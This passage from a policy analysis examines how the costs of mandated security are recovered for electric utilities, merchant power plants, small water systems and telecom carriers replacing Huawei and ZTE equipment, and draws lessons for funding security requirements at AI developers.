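These figures cover paperwork and leave out the cost of the security itself. FERC counts two hours a year, or $154.60, for each organization under the standard on physical attacks, which would not cover physical protection such as fencing. The $10.5 million for CIP-015, the newest standard, is about $26,000 for each of 400 organizations and excludes the sensors, the data storage and the analysts who investigate alarms. Duke Energy's $137 million of cybersecurity capital alone is about twice FERC's yearly paperwork figure for the whole country.

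Customers also pay for the organization that writes and enforces the rules. In 2004, FERC set up a staff task force on ways to fund NERC that would keep it independent of the utilities it oversees. Section 215 then required NERC to divide its charges fairly "among end users", the people and businesses that consume the electricity. NERC bills the companies that deliver power to these customers, broadly in proportion to the electricity the customers use, and the companies pass on the cost. NERC therefore needs no yearly appropriation from Congress or donations from the industry, although FERC reviews its budget.

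### The profit on equipment

The CIP standards let a utility choose how to comply, which leaves room for the Averch-Johnson effect, the preference for equipment that Averch and Johnson predicted. A hypothetical utility could meet a monitoring requirement either with an outside service at $2.4 million a year or with $10 million of equipment that lasts ten years and costs $1 million a year to run. Its investors require a 7 percent return, and the commission allows 8 percent. The table gives ten-year totals, discounted to today at 7 percent and ignoring taxes.

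| | Outside service | Own equipment |
|---|---|---|
| What the work really costs | $16.86m | $17.02m |
| What customers pay | $16.86m | $17.45m |
| What investors gain | $0 | $0.43m |

The service is slightly cheaper, but the utility is better off financially with the equipment, which costs customers about $590,000 more. If the commission allowed a return of only 6 percent, the utility would prefer the service.

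The Missouri case gives this idea only mixed support. In the same order that refused the $3.5 million for future security expenses, the Missouri Public Service Commission added to KCP&L's rate base $292.6 million of pollution controls that environmental rules required at a coal plant. It accepted the full amount its staff had found prudent. The commission was not simply choosing equipment over expenses, because the pollution controls were already in service and the security money was a forecast. A manager might still conclude from the order that equipment is the safer way to comply.

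Utilities may also not find the reward worth pursuing at this scale. KCP&L told the appeals court that it consistently earned less than its authorized return, and such a company may gain nothing from a larger rate base. FERC's voluntary incentive offered a return on security expenses as well, but no utility had asked for it by September 2024.

Regulators rely mainly on prudence review to catch unnecessary purchases. In the Missouri case, the Sierra Club challenged the spending on the coal plant, arguing that falling gas prices had made it cheaper to close. The company answered with four later studies that supported the project. Elsewhere in the order, the commission conceded that these reviews are not a strong incentive to control costs, because the utility holds the information a challenger needs. That weakness is probably worse for cybersecurity, where much of the evidence is confidential.

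### Slow rules and proof of compliance

The process that gives utilities a say in the standards also delays their adoption. The third draft of version 5 went out for comment in September 2012, and FERC approved the final text in November 2013. The requirements for high- and medium-impact systems were due to take effect in April 2016, three and a half years after that draft, and those for low-impact systems a year later. FERC had approved version 4 in April 2012, but version 5 replaced it before it took effect.

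Gross defended the long timetable, arguing that drafts, votes and delayed deadlines give companies warning of a new standard and time to put it into practice. That reasoning also weakened KCP&L's request, because a cost the company has expected for years is hard to call extraordinary. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a specific threat, as it did for monitoring inside networks, but it still has to wait for the draft.

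Another complaint is that utilities spend money proving compliance instead of improving security. FERC's figure of 833,369 hours equals about 400 people working full time on records for a year. Before version 5 took effect, NERC had six utilities adopt parts of it early. One said that about 70 percent of its existing processes still applied, but that it had to revise all of its documentation.

Some of this effort does improve security. The six utilities reported that staff need clear written procedures to protect equipment as well as to satisfy an auditor, and some saw an advantage in having one person carry out a procedure and another check it. The vague rules of 2003 also show what can happen when nobody can tell whether a company is complying. FERC's main answer to the complaint is that its standards let each company choose the approach that suits its systems. But a utility that picks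 an unusual method may have to explain more in an audit, which could push companies toward whatever is easiest to document.

FERC said in 2004 that NERC's standards should be "a floor" and that utilities should aim higher. State rate cases can discourage them from doing so, because required spending is easier to defend than extra spending.

### Security costs and rising bills

In 2025 the politics of electricity bills made it harder to assume that customers would pay for whatever a utility needed. Georgia voters removed two members of the state's utility commission that November after a campaign about power bills. In Kansas, Evergy, which now owns KCP&L, applied for higher rates in January, and the Kansas Corporation Commission's *Order Approving Unanimous Settlement Agreement* (2025) closed the case in September. Evergy asked for an increase of $196.4 million a year and settled for $128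 million, or 65 percent of its request, according to Hutch Post's *KCC approves $128M rate increase for Evergy* (2025). It reached the settlement after months of negotiation with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and groups representing schools and businesses. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would still pay about $8.47 more each month.

Security is a small part of increases like these. The United States has roughly 130 million households, and if they alone paid for all of FERC's estimated CIP paperwork, each would pay about 50 cents a year. Even if the real cost of compliance were ten times as high, each would pay about $5, a twentieth of the Evergy increase. Utilities may absorb the cost of the CIP standards easily in part because it is small compared with the cost of power plants and wires. Security spending can still be cut when a commission or a settlement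 reduces the total, because the company then has to decide what to postpone. It cannot postpone compliance with a mandatory standard, so the cut may fall on security work that no rule requires.

Utilities have also recovered much larger mandated costs. KCP&L split the projected $1.23 billion cost of pollution controls at its coal plant equally with another utility. In 2011, before most of the spending, it asked the Kansas commission to approve the project, and Missouri accepted its share four years later. Advance approval protects the company from a later finding that it should never have started the project, and utilities could use the same procedure for an expensive security mandate. Approval would be harder to win from commissioners worried about reelection or household budgets.

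In the Evergy case, one of the three Kansas commissioners, Dwight Keen, objected even to the transmission surcharge, which moves costs onto bills with the least delay. He partly dissented from the order because it set a 9.7 percent return on equity for that surcharge. According to the Kansas Corporation Commission, he called the return excessive and warned that it could make electricity less affordable. The return applies to a substation's security equipment as well as its wires.

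## Competitive power plants and small water systems

Merchant generators, which own power plants and sell electricity at market prices, must meet the CIP standards without a regulated rate to cover the cost. Small water systems do charge rates, but a system may have only a few hundred households to share the bill. In both cases, customers may not end up paying for required security.

### When a market price covers the cost

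In much of the United States, a regional grid operator runs auctions for power. Each plant offers its output at a price, usually close to what it spends on fuel, and the operator takes the cheapest offers until it has enough. It pays every accepted plant the price of the most expensive offer it took.

A new cost reaches customers through this auction only if the plant that sets the price bears it. Suppose a rule adds $2 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from gas plants. If a gas plant sets the price, the price rises by $2 and every gas plant recovers the cost. Hydroelectric plants also receive the extra $2, although the rule costs them nothing. If the rule applies only to coal plants and a gas plant still sets the price, the price does not change and the coal plants' owners earn $2 less on each megawatt-hour they sell.

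Most security spending is fixed, so it rarely works like this. An owner that added fixed costs to its energy offer would risk losing a sale that would have more than covered its fuel. It therefore has reason to leave them out, even if all its rivals have the same costs. It has to recover them from the margin the plant earns when the price is above its fuel cost, or from a capacity auction, which some regions hold to pay plants for being available in a future year. In that auction, an owner can ask for the fixed sum it needs to keep the plant open.

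For example, a 500-megawatt plant spends $800,000 a year on security compliance, or $1,600 per megawatt. Before the rule, the capacity price was $30,000 per megawatt.

| Who bears the new cost | Capacity price | What the 500-megawatt plant recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Every plant, at $1,600 per megawatt | $31,600 | All $800,000 |
| This plant only, and another plant sets the price | $30,000 | Nothing |
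| This plant only, and it sets the price, with a rival ready to sell at $30,500 | Just under $30,500 | Almost $250,000 |

Plant size also affects cost recovery. If a 100-megawatt plant has to spend the same $800,000, its cost is $8,000 per megawatt. A price increase of $1,600 per megawatt covers only a fifth of that, even though the rule applies to everyone.

These costs are small relative to a plant's revenue. The 500-megawatt plant would take in about $88 million a year if it ran at half capacity and sold power at $40 per megawatt-hour, and compliance would cost less than 1 percent of that.

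### New England's designated plants

New England's merchant plants were close to the case in the second row of the table. ISO New England, the region's grid operator, designates certain facilities as critical to the limits on power flows that keep one failure from spreading. It began with transmission facilities in 2013 and added power plants in 2014. A designated plant has to meet the CIP requirements for medium-impact systems, while a rival without the designation may only have to meet the low-impact ones. The operator said that this added significant costs in most cases and that owners could not recover them under its tariff, the prices and terms it files with FERC.

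FERC's *Order Accepting Proposed Rate Schedule* (2020) reports the owners' figures for these costs. They said a facility had spent between $300,000 and $2.1 million when it was first designated, and between $100,000 and $800,000 a year after that. The owners, who included Vistra, NRG, NextEra and Cogentrix, gave these figures while asking for repayment, so the upper end may describe an unusual plant.

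Talks about repayment started in 2015 and took almost five years. The operator's proposal won 63.84 percent of the vote in NEPOOL, which represents participants in the region's power market, but it needed 66.67 percent for NEPOOL's formal support. The operator filed the proposal with FERC anyway in January 2020, and FERC accepted it that May.

The new rate, Schedule 17, works like a rider. A plant owner files its extra compliance costs with FERC. Once FERC approves them, the grid operator bills the region's transmission customers in proportion to their use of the network and passes the money to the owner. The plant still sells its power at market prices. Merchant generators can therefore recover the cost of a security mandate if a regulator creates a procedure for it.

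Customers' representatives raised little opposition to the principle. The New England States Committee on Electricity, which represents the region's governments, supported the plan on the conditions that the charge cover only costs caused by the designation and that no owner collect the same cost twice. It also asked FERC to say that the plan set no broad precedent. FERC left the overlap between Schedule 17 and other revenue to be addressed in each owner's individual filing.

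The designation probably made the owners' case easier. The grid operator had chosen them to bear a cost that their competitors did not, for the benefit of the whole network. A merchant generator whose rivals all had the same duty would find it harder to explain why the market price did not already include the expense.

### Costs from before the filing

By 2020 the owners had been paying for compliance for about five years, and they wanted to recover those costs as well. They relied on the 2005 law, which required FERC to allow recovery of "all prudently incurred costs" of meeting the mandatory standards. FERC allowed recovery only of costs incurred after an owner's own filing took effect.

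The owners asked FERC to reconsider, arguing that the result was confiscatory because it denied them a chance to recover money they had spent in the public interest. FERC's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2020) answered that the owners had been selling in New England's markets all along and had not claimed that those markets kept them from recovering the costs. NEPOOL had told FERC that some generators considered the costs unrecoverable in the markets, but an owner could hardly prove this, because a market price doesn't show which expenses it covers. FERC treated the opportunity to sell as an opportunity to recover the costs, without calculating how much anyone had recovered.

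Cogentrix and Vistra took the case to the federal appeals court in Washington, which sided with FERC in January 2022. Randolph (2022), writing for the court in *Cogentrix Energy Power Management, LLC v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, relied on two linked rules. A utility may charge only the rates it has on file, and FERC may not raise current rates to make up for a past shortfall. Congress had made the promise of "all" prudent costs subject to the usual requirements for federal rates, which the court read to include both rules. FERC's lawyers gave the example that an owner can use the price of last year's software license to estimate next year's costs but cannot charge next year's customers for last year's license.

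The owners also argued that the 2005 law gave customers notice that they would be billed. Courts allow later adjustments when customers know at the time of sale that a price is provisional, and a formula on file with FERC gives them that notice. A transmission owner with a formula rate can therefore collect last year's overspending through its annual true-up. The merchant generators had the same legal duty and the same promise from Congress, but they had no formula on file to give customers that notice.

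FERC made one concession by letting owners recover the undepreciated part of their earlier equipment purchases through Schedule 17. An owner at the top of the range would have spent $2.1 million at the start and $800,000 in each of four later years, or $5.3 million through 2019. If the $2.1 million all went on equipment with a ten-year life, and the owner's filing took effect when the equipment was five years old, Schedule 17 could repay $1.05 million. The other $4.25 million, about 80 percent of the total, would have to come from market revenue or shareholders. An owner that had relied more on staff and outside services would have recovered less, because those costs cannot be depreciated.

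The merchant generators complied for years without any special cost recovery, and in these proceedings they asked for money rather than an exemption. A security mandate can therefore work in a competitive industry without guaranteed recovery. This evidence only covers a cheap mandate, though. The owners' highest estimate for five years of compliance is about 6 percent of one year's revenue at the hypothetical 500-megawatt plant, which does not show how they would have reacted to a rule that cost them a tenth of their revenue every year.

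### No separate payment for voluntary security

FERC was less accommodating when merchant generators asked for the federal cybersecurity incentive. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents competitive power companies, argued in that rulemaking that Congress had meant the incentive for every utility under FERC's authority. It proposed either a formula rate covering only approved security costs or a separate filing for them. California's utility commission and state water project objected that this would interfere with competitive markets.

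FERC agreed with the objectors. A market seller's only alternative would be to give up market prices altogether, a drastic step for a few million dollars of security equipment. According to Morgan Lewis, the seller would also need new accounting systems, because FERC exempts most market sellers from its record-keeping rules, and it could not recover the cost of setting them up.

The dissenting commissioner thought the exclusion was far too broad. In *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, Danly (2023) pointed out that FERC had counted more than 2,500 market-price sellers in 2019, and that generators already combine market and cost-based rates. A plant can sell its energy at market prices while it collects a cost-based payment for reactive power, which keeps the grid's voltage steady. In July 2023, FERC's Order No. 893-A dealt with market-price sellers that also make separate sales at cost-based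 rates carrying the incentive, so the exclusion may be narrower in practice than the original rule suggested.

The main worry about a separate security charge is that customers could pay twice. If the plant that sets the market price has the same security costs as its competitors and can include them in its offer, customers already pay those costs through the market price, and a surcharge would bill them again. Schedule 17 reduces that risk by covering only the extra cost of a designation that most rivals do not have. A reward for voluntary security is not limited in this way, so a regulator would have to guess how much of the cost the market already repays.

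More companies that have no regulated rate of their own may soon have to meet grid standards. A Utility Dive article on FERC's approval of 11 updated CIP standards also covered a recommendation that data centers and other large power users register with NERC, which would begin to subject them to reliability standards.

### How deregulated plants met a pollution rule

A firm without a regulated return may comply with a rule by a different method than a firm with one. Economists have studied this with pollution, where regulators can check both the equipment and the results. *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie 2010) examines how power plants in the eastern United States responded to a trading program for nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. A plant needed a permit for each ton it emitted. It could install expensive equipment that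 removed most of the gas, make cheaper changes to how it burned coal, or buy permits from plants that had cut their emissions more than they needed to.

Before the program, some states had restructured their electricity industries so that plants sold power at market prices, while others had kept traditional regulation. Coal plants with similar technology therefore had to meet the same pollution rule with different prospects of recovering the cost. *Emissions Trading, Electricity Industry Restructuring and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie 2005), an earlier conference version of the paper, describes a discrete-choice model of the compliance decision, which estimates how the features of each option affect the chance that a firm will pick it.

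Deregulated plants were less likely than regulated or publicly owned plants to choose the more capital-intensive options. As a result, a larger share of the permitted emissions came from states with restructured electricity markets, where smog tended to be worse.

The finding fits the Averch-Johnson prediction that a regulated company will prefer equipment, but the difference might also come from the merchant owners. Their revenue is less certain, so investors may want a higher return before they fund a long-lived asset. Suppose pollution equipment costs $50 million and lasts 15 years. A regulated utility that pays 8 percent for capital needs to save about $5.8 million a year on permits to break even, while a merchant generator that pays 13 percent needs to save $7.7 million. If the equipment would save $7 million a year, it makes financial sense for the utility to build and for the merchant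 generator to buy permits.

Security buyers have a similar choice between owning equipment and renting a service. In the earlier example of network monitoring, the two cost almost the same for a utility whose investors required a 7 percent return. For a merchant generator whose investors required 13 percent, the equipment would cost $15.4 million over ten years in today's money and the service $13.0 million, so it would choose the service. That could be better for customers if both methods stop the same attacks, but it would be worse if the rented service is easier to break into.

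The pollution program differs from a security rule in other ways. Plants could trade pollution permits because a ton removed at one plant offset a ton emitted at another, at least in the region's total, but better security at one company does not make up for a theft at another. Inspectors can also measure smokestack emissions, while a company that has bought too little security may look the same as a well-protected one until someone breaks in. Merchant firms would therefore have more room to choose cheap methods under a security rule than under the pollution program, unless the rule specified the protections or inspectors tested them.

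### The EPA's water memorandum

Water systems, like electric utilities, are local monopolies that charge rates, but the federal attempt to check their cybersecurity lasted only about seven months. On March 3, 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent a memorandum telling states to assess cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems. State agencies, which enforce most drinking water rules, normally inspect each community system's water source, treatment, pumps, controls and management every three years in a sanitary survey. The EPA reasoned that the existing rules already covered computers because they were now part of the controls. If inspectors found a significant weakness, the state would have to make the system fix it.

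Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the federal appeals court in St. Louis to set the memorandum aside. The American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, which represents small systems, joined the case. In July the court suspended the memorandum while it considered the challenge. The EPA withdrew the memorandum in October, and the court never ruled on the merits.

The challengers objected on legal grounds to both the EPA's procedure and its authority. An agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments before it creates a new duty. The challengers said that the EPA had avoided this by presenting a new duty as a reading of an old rule. They also argued that Congress had already dealt with the subject in the America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, which required systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks and certify to the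 EPA that they had done so. The memorandum would have covered smaller systems as well and replaced the self-assessment with a state inspection.

Opponents also objected to the cost. States would have had to train or hire inspectors who understood industrial computers, and water systems would have had to pay for any fixes the inspectors required. The memorandum provided no dedicated money for either, so opponents could call it an unfunded mandate. The water associations also worried that inspection reports could become public and reveal weaknesses to attackers.

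Even if Congress had paid for every repair, the states could still have objected to the missing comment period and the limits of the 2018 law. A new statute would have resolved those objections but left small systems with the same bills. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that a security mandate fails without funding, although the cost probably gave the states and the associations a stronger reason to sue. For the electricity industry, Congress had settled both the legal and the cost questions in the 2005 law, before the first security standards took effect.

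### What a small system can collect

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, which serve the same people all year. Roughly 40,000 of them serve 3,300 people or fewer, and over half serve 500 or fewer. Most Americans get their water from a few thousand large systems, so a rule that left out every small one would still protect most of the population.

A small water system can legally recover its costs from customers, but it has few customers to share them. The table uses an assumed cost of $50,000 a year for basic security at any system, which covers part of a specialist's time and some software, and an assumed household size of 2.5 people.

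| People served | Households | Yearly cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | $250.00 |
| 3,300 | 1,320 | $37.88 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | $12.50 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | $1.25 |

The real difference would be smaller, because a large system has more to protect than a village with one well and a manual pump. Some difference would remain, because some of the work, such as learning what the rules require, takes a similar effort everywhere. In many towns, elected officials approve the rates and must also raise money from the same households to fix leaking pipes. Few customers in a city of 100,000 would notice the cost of paying for security through an ordinary rate increase, but doing so in a village of 500 could meet strong opposition.

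Some protections cost almost nothing. In November 2023, the month after the EPA withdrew its memorandum, hackers whom federal agencies linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the staff had to run the affected equipment by hand. Federal agencies advised other owners of such controllers to change the default password, 1111, and disconnect the devices from the open internet. Affordability is a poor argument against requiring steps like these, though a much better one against requiring constant monitoring or a full-time security officer.

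Systems could also share the expensive parts. If ten villages of 500 people split the cost of one $50,000-a-year service, each household would pay $25 a year instead of $250. Someone would have to organize this, and the villages would need to trust one provider with access to all ten systems.

### Federal water rules and money in 2026

The 2018 law remained the main federal security requirement for drinking water after the memorandum was withdrawn. Every five years, systems that serve more than 3,300 people must review their risks, including those to their computers, and update their emergency plans. The largest had to certify their latest reviews by March 2025, and those serving fewer than 50,000 people had until June 30, 2026. The law does not require specific protections, and it does not cover the roughly 40,000 smallest systems.

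Even this modest duty has been hard to enforce. In May 2024, the EPA said that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September had violated basic requirements of the law. Some lacked complete risk assessments or emergency plans, and inspectors found default passwords still in use. All of these systems serve more than 3,300 people, so the failures cannot be explained by how few customers the smallest systems have.

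Representative Rick Crawford of Arkansas introduced a bill in 2024, and again in 2025, to create a standards body for water systems like the one for the electric grid. Industry experts would draft cybersecurity requirements and the EPA would approve them. The bill would answer the main legal objection to the 2023 memorandum, because the authority would come from Congress, but water systems would still have to find the money to comply.

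Federal money is available, but little of it is set aside for security. In his dissent, Danly quoted Senator Joe Manchin's 2023 statement that the 2021 infrastructure law had provided $1.9 billion for cybersecurity across transportation, energy and water. The same law put $11.7 billion over five years into state funds that lend to drinking water systems for general improvements. States had to give 49 percent of that to disadvantaged communities as grants or forgivable loans. A system can use these funds for cybersecurity, but its application competes with requests for new pipes and treatment plants.

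The last of those five yearly installments was for the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026. The state funds can keep lending as earlier borrowers repay them, but an ordinary loan only spreads the cost over time. A village of 200 households that borrows $100,000 for security equipment still has to collect $500 from each household, plus interest.

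## Phone carriers and federal reimbursement for removing Chinese equipment

Congress has also paid private companies directly for security work that federal rules required. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020, the government reimburses smaller phone and internet carriers for replacing equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers. Carriers resemble AI developers more than electric utilities do in that they compete for customers. Most carriers in the program eventually received an allocation equal to their full approved cost, but more than half of it came almost three years after the first part.

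### Which carriers had to replace their equipment

American officials feared that China's government could use Chinese equipment to spy on networks or disrupt them. Large carriers had mostly avoided it. A House committee report said that smaller carriers may have bought it because it was cheap, because they did not know the risks, or both.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and internet networks, wrote the removal rule in December 2020 and published it in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2021). The rule requires carriers that receive universal service support, which includes federal subsidies for service in remote areas, to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their entire networks, including the parts that receive no subsidy. Any carrier that accepts reimbursement must do the same. Other carriers can keep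 their old equipment if they report what they have bought since August 2018.

The government therefore attached the requirement to federal money instead of imposing it on the whole industry. A carrier could avoid the requirement by giving up the subsidy and the reimbursement, although a rural carrier that depended on the subsidy had little choice.

Several commenters told the FCC that a duty to replace equipment without reimbursement would be an unfunded mandate. The FCC responded by suspending the duty until Congress appropriated money. Only two subsidized carriers with suspect equipment appeared to have too many customers to qualify for reimbursement. The FCC decided that they should remove the equipment anyway, reasoning that larger companies were more likely to be able to pay.

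At that point the program was open to carriers with up to 2 million customers. Later that month, Congress raised the limit to 10 million but gave carriers under the old limit first claim on the money.

### Eligible costs and the review of claims

The FCC reimburses the reasonable cost of equipment comparable to what the carrier removes, including installation, engineering and legal work. It expects carriers to choose the cheapest close match. Because carriers could no longer buy new 3G equipment, those with 3G networks could buy 4G equipment that they could later upgrade to 5G. Carriers have to pay for any further improvements themselves.

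The FCC refused to cover revenue that carriers lost while they switched networks. It reasoned that such claims would be speculative and could use up the money before every carrier received some. It also rejected a proposal to pay for both the remaining value of the old equipment and the cost of its replacement, which would have given carriers a windfall and an unfair advantage over their competitors.

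The rules on timing encouraged carriers to act early. Equipment bought after the government's restrictions began does not qualify, so carriers could not buy cheap Huawei equipment and then have taxpayers replace it. Carriers could also claim the cost of replacement work done since April 2018, more than two years before the program had any money. FERC was less generous to merchant generators in New England, refusing to repay most of what they had spent before they filed for recovery.

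To join the program, a carrier submitted a cost estimate, using prices from an FCC catalog or its own documented figures. The FCC then allocated money to the carrier, which drew on it by submitting invoices. The accounting firm Ernst & Young administers the fund, and its reviewers and FCC staff check each claim. They consider whether carriers normally incur such a cost when switching suppliers, how the price compares with the alternatives, and what the new equipment does that the old equipment did not.

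Carriers had filed 57,743 reimbursement claims by May 29, 2026, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). That is about 460 for each of the 126 applications from the first-priority group. Reviews took about two weeks on average in the first quarter of 2026. The FCC has judged fewer than one payment in a thousand improper.

Carriers must also report their progress every 90 days and their spending twice a year, and the FCC can inspect their sites. In May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications Services for keeping inspectors out of two locations. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reported that a provider in Utah agreed to pay $11,000 after admitting that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment. These sums are small, but a carrier that breaks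 the rules and does not correct the violation must also repay everything it received.

### From $1.6 billion to $4.98 billion

FCC staff first estimated that the program would need at least $1.6 billion. Congress appropriated $1.9 billion in December 2020. Carriers then asked for about $5.6 billion (Converge Digest, 2022). The FCC approved estimates of $4.98 billion, about three times its staff's original figure.

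| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | FCC staff's minimum estimate | $1.6bn |
| December 2020 | First appropriation | $1.9bn |
| Early 2022 | Carriers' first requests | $5.6bn |
| July 2022 | Cost estimates that the FCC approved | $4.98bn |
| March 2025 | FCC's loan from the Treasury | $3.08bn |
| May 2026 | Total claims that the FCC had approved for payment | $1.49bn |
| September 2026 | FCC's repayment of the loan | $3.08bn |

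FCC Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel gave Congress three reasons for the growth (Benton Institute, *Chairwoman Rosenworcel's Update on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program*, 2022). Congress had let more carriers apply, early estimates had left out some costs that the law covered, and inflation, supply problems and the one-year deadline for the work had raised prices. Congress had set that deadline, so only inflation and supply problems were largely outside the government's control.

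The appropriation could not cover even the carriers with first claim on the money, whose approved estimates totaled $4.64 billion. The FCC gave each one about 39.5 percent of its estimate.

In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, and the FCC borrowed all of it in March 2025. In April, it raised funding for the first-priority carriers to 100 percent of their original cost estimates. The remainder went to Level 3 Communications, whose applications the FCC had previously denied for lack of money, and covered 29.79 percent of that company's approved costs.

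Congress directed the FCC to repay the loan by auctioning licenses to use the airwaves. The June 2026 auction drew winning bids of $3.572 billion, and the FCC had repaid the Treasury by September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). The winning bidders supplied the cash, but the public still bore the cost, because the government could have spent the proceeds on something else.

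### A full duty on partial payment

Carriers still had to remove all their listed equipment despite the shortfall in reimbursement. The FCC had made the removal duty depend on an appropriation, and $1.9 billion met that condition even though it was less than 40 percent of the approved cost. For example, a carrier with an approved estimate of $10 million would be allocated $3.95 million. It could find the other $6.05 million itself or ask for more time.

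The law gives a carrier one year to finish after its first payment, and the FCC can extend the deadline by up to six months if the delay is not the carrier's fault. In May 2024, nearly 40 percent of participants reported that they could not finish without more money, according to the FCC. By the end of that year the figure was 50 percent, and 85 percent of requests for more time cited the lack of funding, according to the Competitive Carriers Association's *Statement by CCA President & CEO Tim Donovan* (2024). These figures come from reports to the FCC by the carriers, who wanted the money.

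*Industry wades in as Rosenworcel again asks for Rip and Replace cash* (Lennighan, 2024) reported that the association also said some carriers had shut down parts of their networks where nobody else offered service. Customers there lost their connection to emergency services. One of the program's rules may have made the long wait harder. Participating carriers could not buy new Huawei parts, even to repair networks they were about to replace, so they had to rely on spares they already owned.

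The delay in federal funding also left Chinese equipment that the government considered dangerous in some American networks for years.

### Progress after the top-up

The first payment from the new money, on May 8, 2025, gave the first-priority carriers another year to finish. That December, they no longer cited a lack of funding as an obstacle, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025). They had certified completion for only 13 of their 126 applications. That figure understated their progress because some carriers that had certified earlier did more work with the new money and had to certify again.

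By mid-June 2026, five weeks after the deadline, carriers had certified 53 of the 126. Despite the funding, about 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting equipment in the latest round of progress reports, up from 17 percent in December, and 15 percent reported a shortage of workers. Broadband Breakfast's *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline* (2026) reported that the Competitive Carriers Association blamed part of that shortage on data center construction.

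In May, the FCC gave 26 companies up to six more months to finish replacing their Chinese equipment. Half of them cited supply problems and seven were waiting for permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). One company had to relocate a migratory bird's nest from a pole, and another, in Alaska, had to move materials by barge and then helicopter. The FCC granted four more extensions in June. One of those carriers, Eltopia Communications, said that a late FCC reimbursement was holding up an equipment shipment, according to Neenan's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). The program was still running that autumn, and the next progress reports were due on September 28 (FCC, 2026).

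By late May 2026 the FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, less than the first appropriation alone. The carriers may never have needed the other $3.08 billion, but the total could also be low because carriers submit invoices after doing the work and have at least 120 days after their work deadline to do so. Some carriers may also have been unwilling to order half a network before they knew who would pay for the rest. The final cost will be clear only after the remaining carriers file their last claims.

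A carrier whose costs have risen since it applied may still have to pay the difference, because the top-up covered only its original estimate. Congress has capped the program at $4.98 billion, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 47, §1603*.

### The 1994 wiretap law

Congress had divided costs differently in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires phone carriers to build their networks so that police with legal authority can intercept calls. Congress authorized $500 million to pay for modifying equipment that carriers had installed by January 1, 1995. An authorization only permits later appropriations, so the law also covered cases where the money did not arrive. If a carrier asked for payment and the government did not agree to cover all the reasonable costs, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or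 significantly upgraded it.

Carriers had to pay for compliance in anything they installed later. They could ask the FCC to find that compliance was not "reasonably achievable", and if the FCC agreed, the government had to either pay for compliance or excuse them from it.

Under CALEA, the duty was suspended when federal money fell short, and the police went without the access they wanted. The FCC's program kept the duty in place, so carriers bore the risk of a shortfall. If CALEA's rule had applied in 2022, a rural carrier with 39.5 percent of its costs covered could have lawfully kept its Huawei equipment until it next upgraded its network.

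CALEA's approach would suit AI developers better than the public. An underfunded developer would be legally compliant, but a foreign intelligence service could still steal its model weights. The cutoff date would also matter less for AI developers than it did for phone companies, because a company that keeps building new data centers would soon do most of its work on equipment the government had never promised to modify.

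### Defining the costs at an AI developer

Public reimbursement answers the objection that a security rule puts some competitors at a disadvantage. Most large carriers had never bought the Chinese equipment, so a small carrier that raised its prices to replace its network could have lost customers to them, like the hypothetical company that recovered only 5 percent of a cost its rivals did not share. With full reimbursement, the small carrier has no reason to raise prices. But the program did nothing for carriers that had already paid more for trusted equipment, while their less careful competitors got newer networks at public expense. AI developers that had already invested heavily in security could make the same complaint, unless a program paid for past work as well.

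The work the FCC paid for was also unusually well defined, because the government lists the forbidden equipment and an inspector can check whether a carrier has removed it. Even so, carriers and their advisers argued about how much they could claim for consultants and whether the paperwork at the end of a project was an eligible cost.

Reviewers would have much more to dispute in an AI developer's reimbursement claims. A stronger access-control system protects model weights, but it also protects payroll and customer data, and the company might have bought it even if no rule required it. FERC had the same problem when it tried to separate voluntary security spending from compliance costs for its incentive.

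The FCC's program and CALEA pay mainly to change equipment that carriers bought before the rules changed, not for carriers' ongoing security costs. Congress could pay to convert an existing data center in the same way. The analysts and guards who work there afterwards are a permanent expense, and a company that relied on appropriations to pay them would depend on Congress to renew the money every year.

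### Rural carriers as sympathetic recipients

Small carriers had unusually broad political support. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked for money for small and rural providers in the committee's *FCC Report Shows Urgency to Pass Spectrum and National Security Act*. Senator Lummis's office (2025) published a letter in which the Wyoming Republican described small operators facing "difficult choices about the future of their services". Senator Luján's office (2024) released an excerpt of a letter from twelve trade associations asking for full funding. The signers included CTIA, the wireless industry's main lobby group, whose largest members had little at stake because the money would not come from them.

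Even with these allies, the carriers waited 29 months after the FCC measured the funding gap in July 2022 for Congress to fill it. The money came in the annual defense bill, as a loan that the government could repay by selling airwaves. Congress has no obvious similar asset to sell to pay for AI security.

AI developers would probably get less sympathy than the carriers did. The carriers had bought equipment that was legal at the time, and some of their customers had no other way to call for help. The few frontier AI developers can raise very large sums from investors, and they chose to build something that foreign governments would want to steal. The FCC made two large carriers cover their own costs because bigger companies are more likely to have the money, and that reason applies even more strongly to AI developers. A customer limit like the FCC's would exclude the most popular AI services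 from reimbursement.

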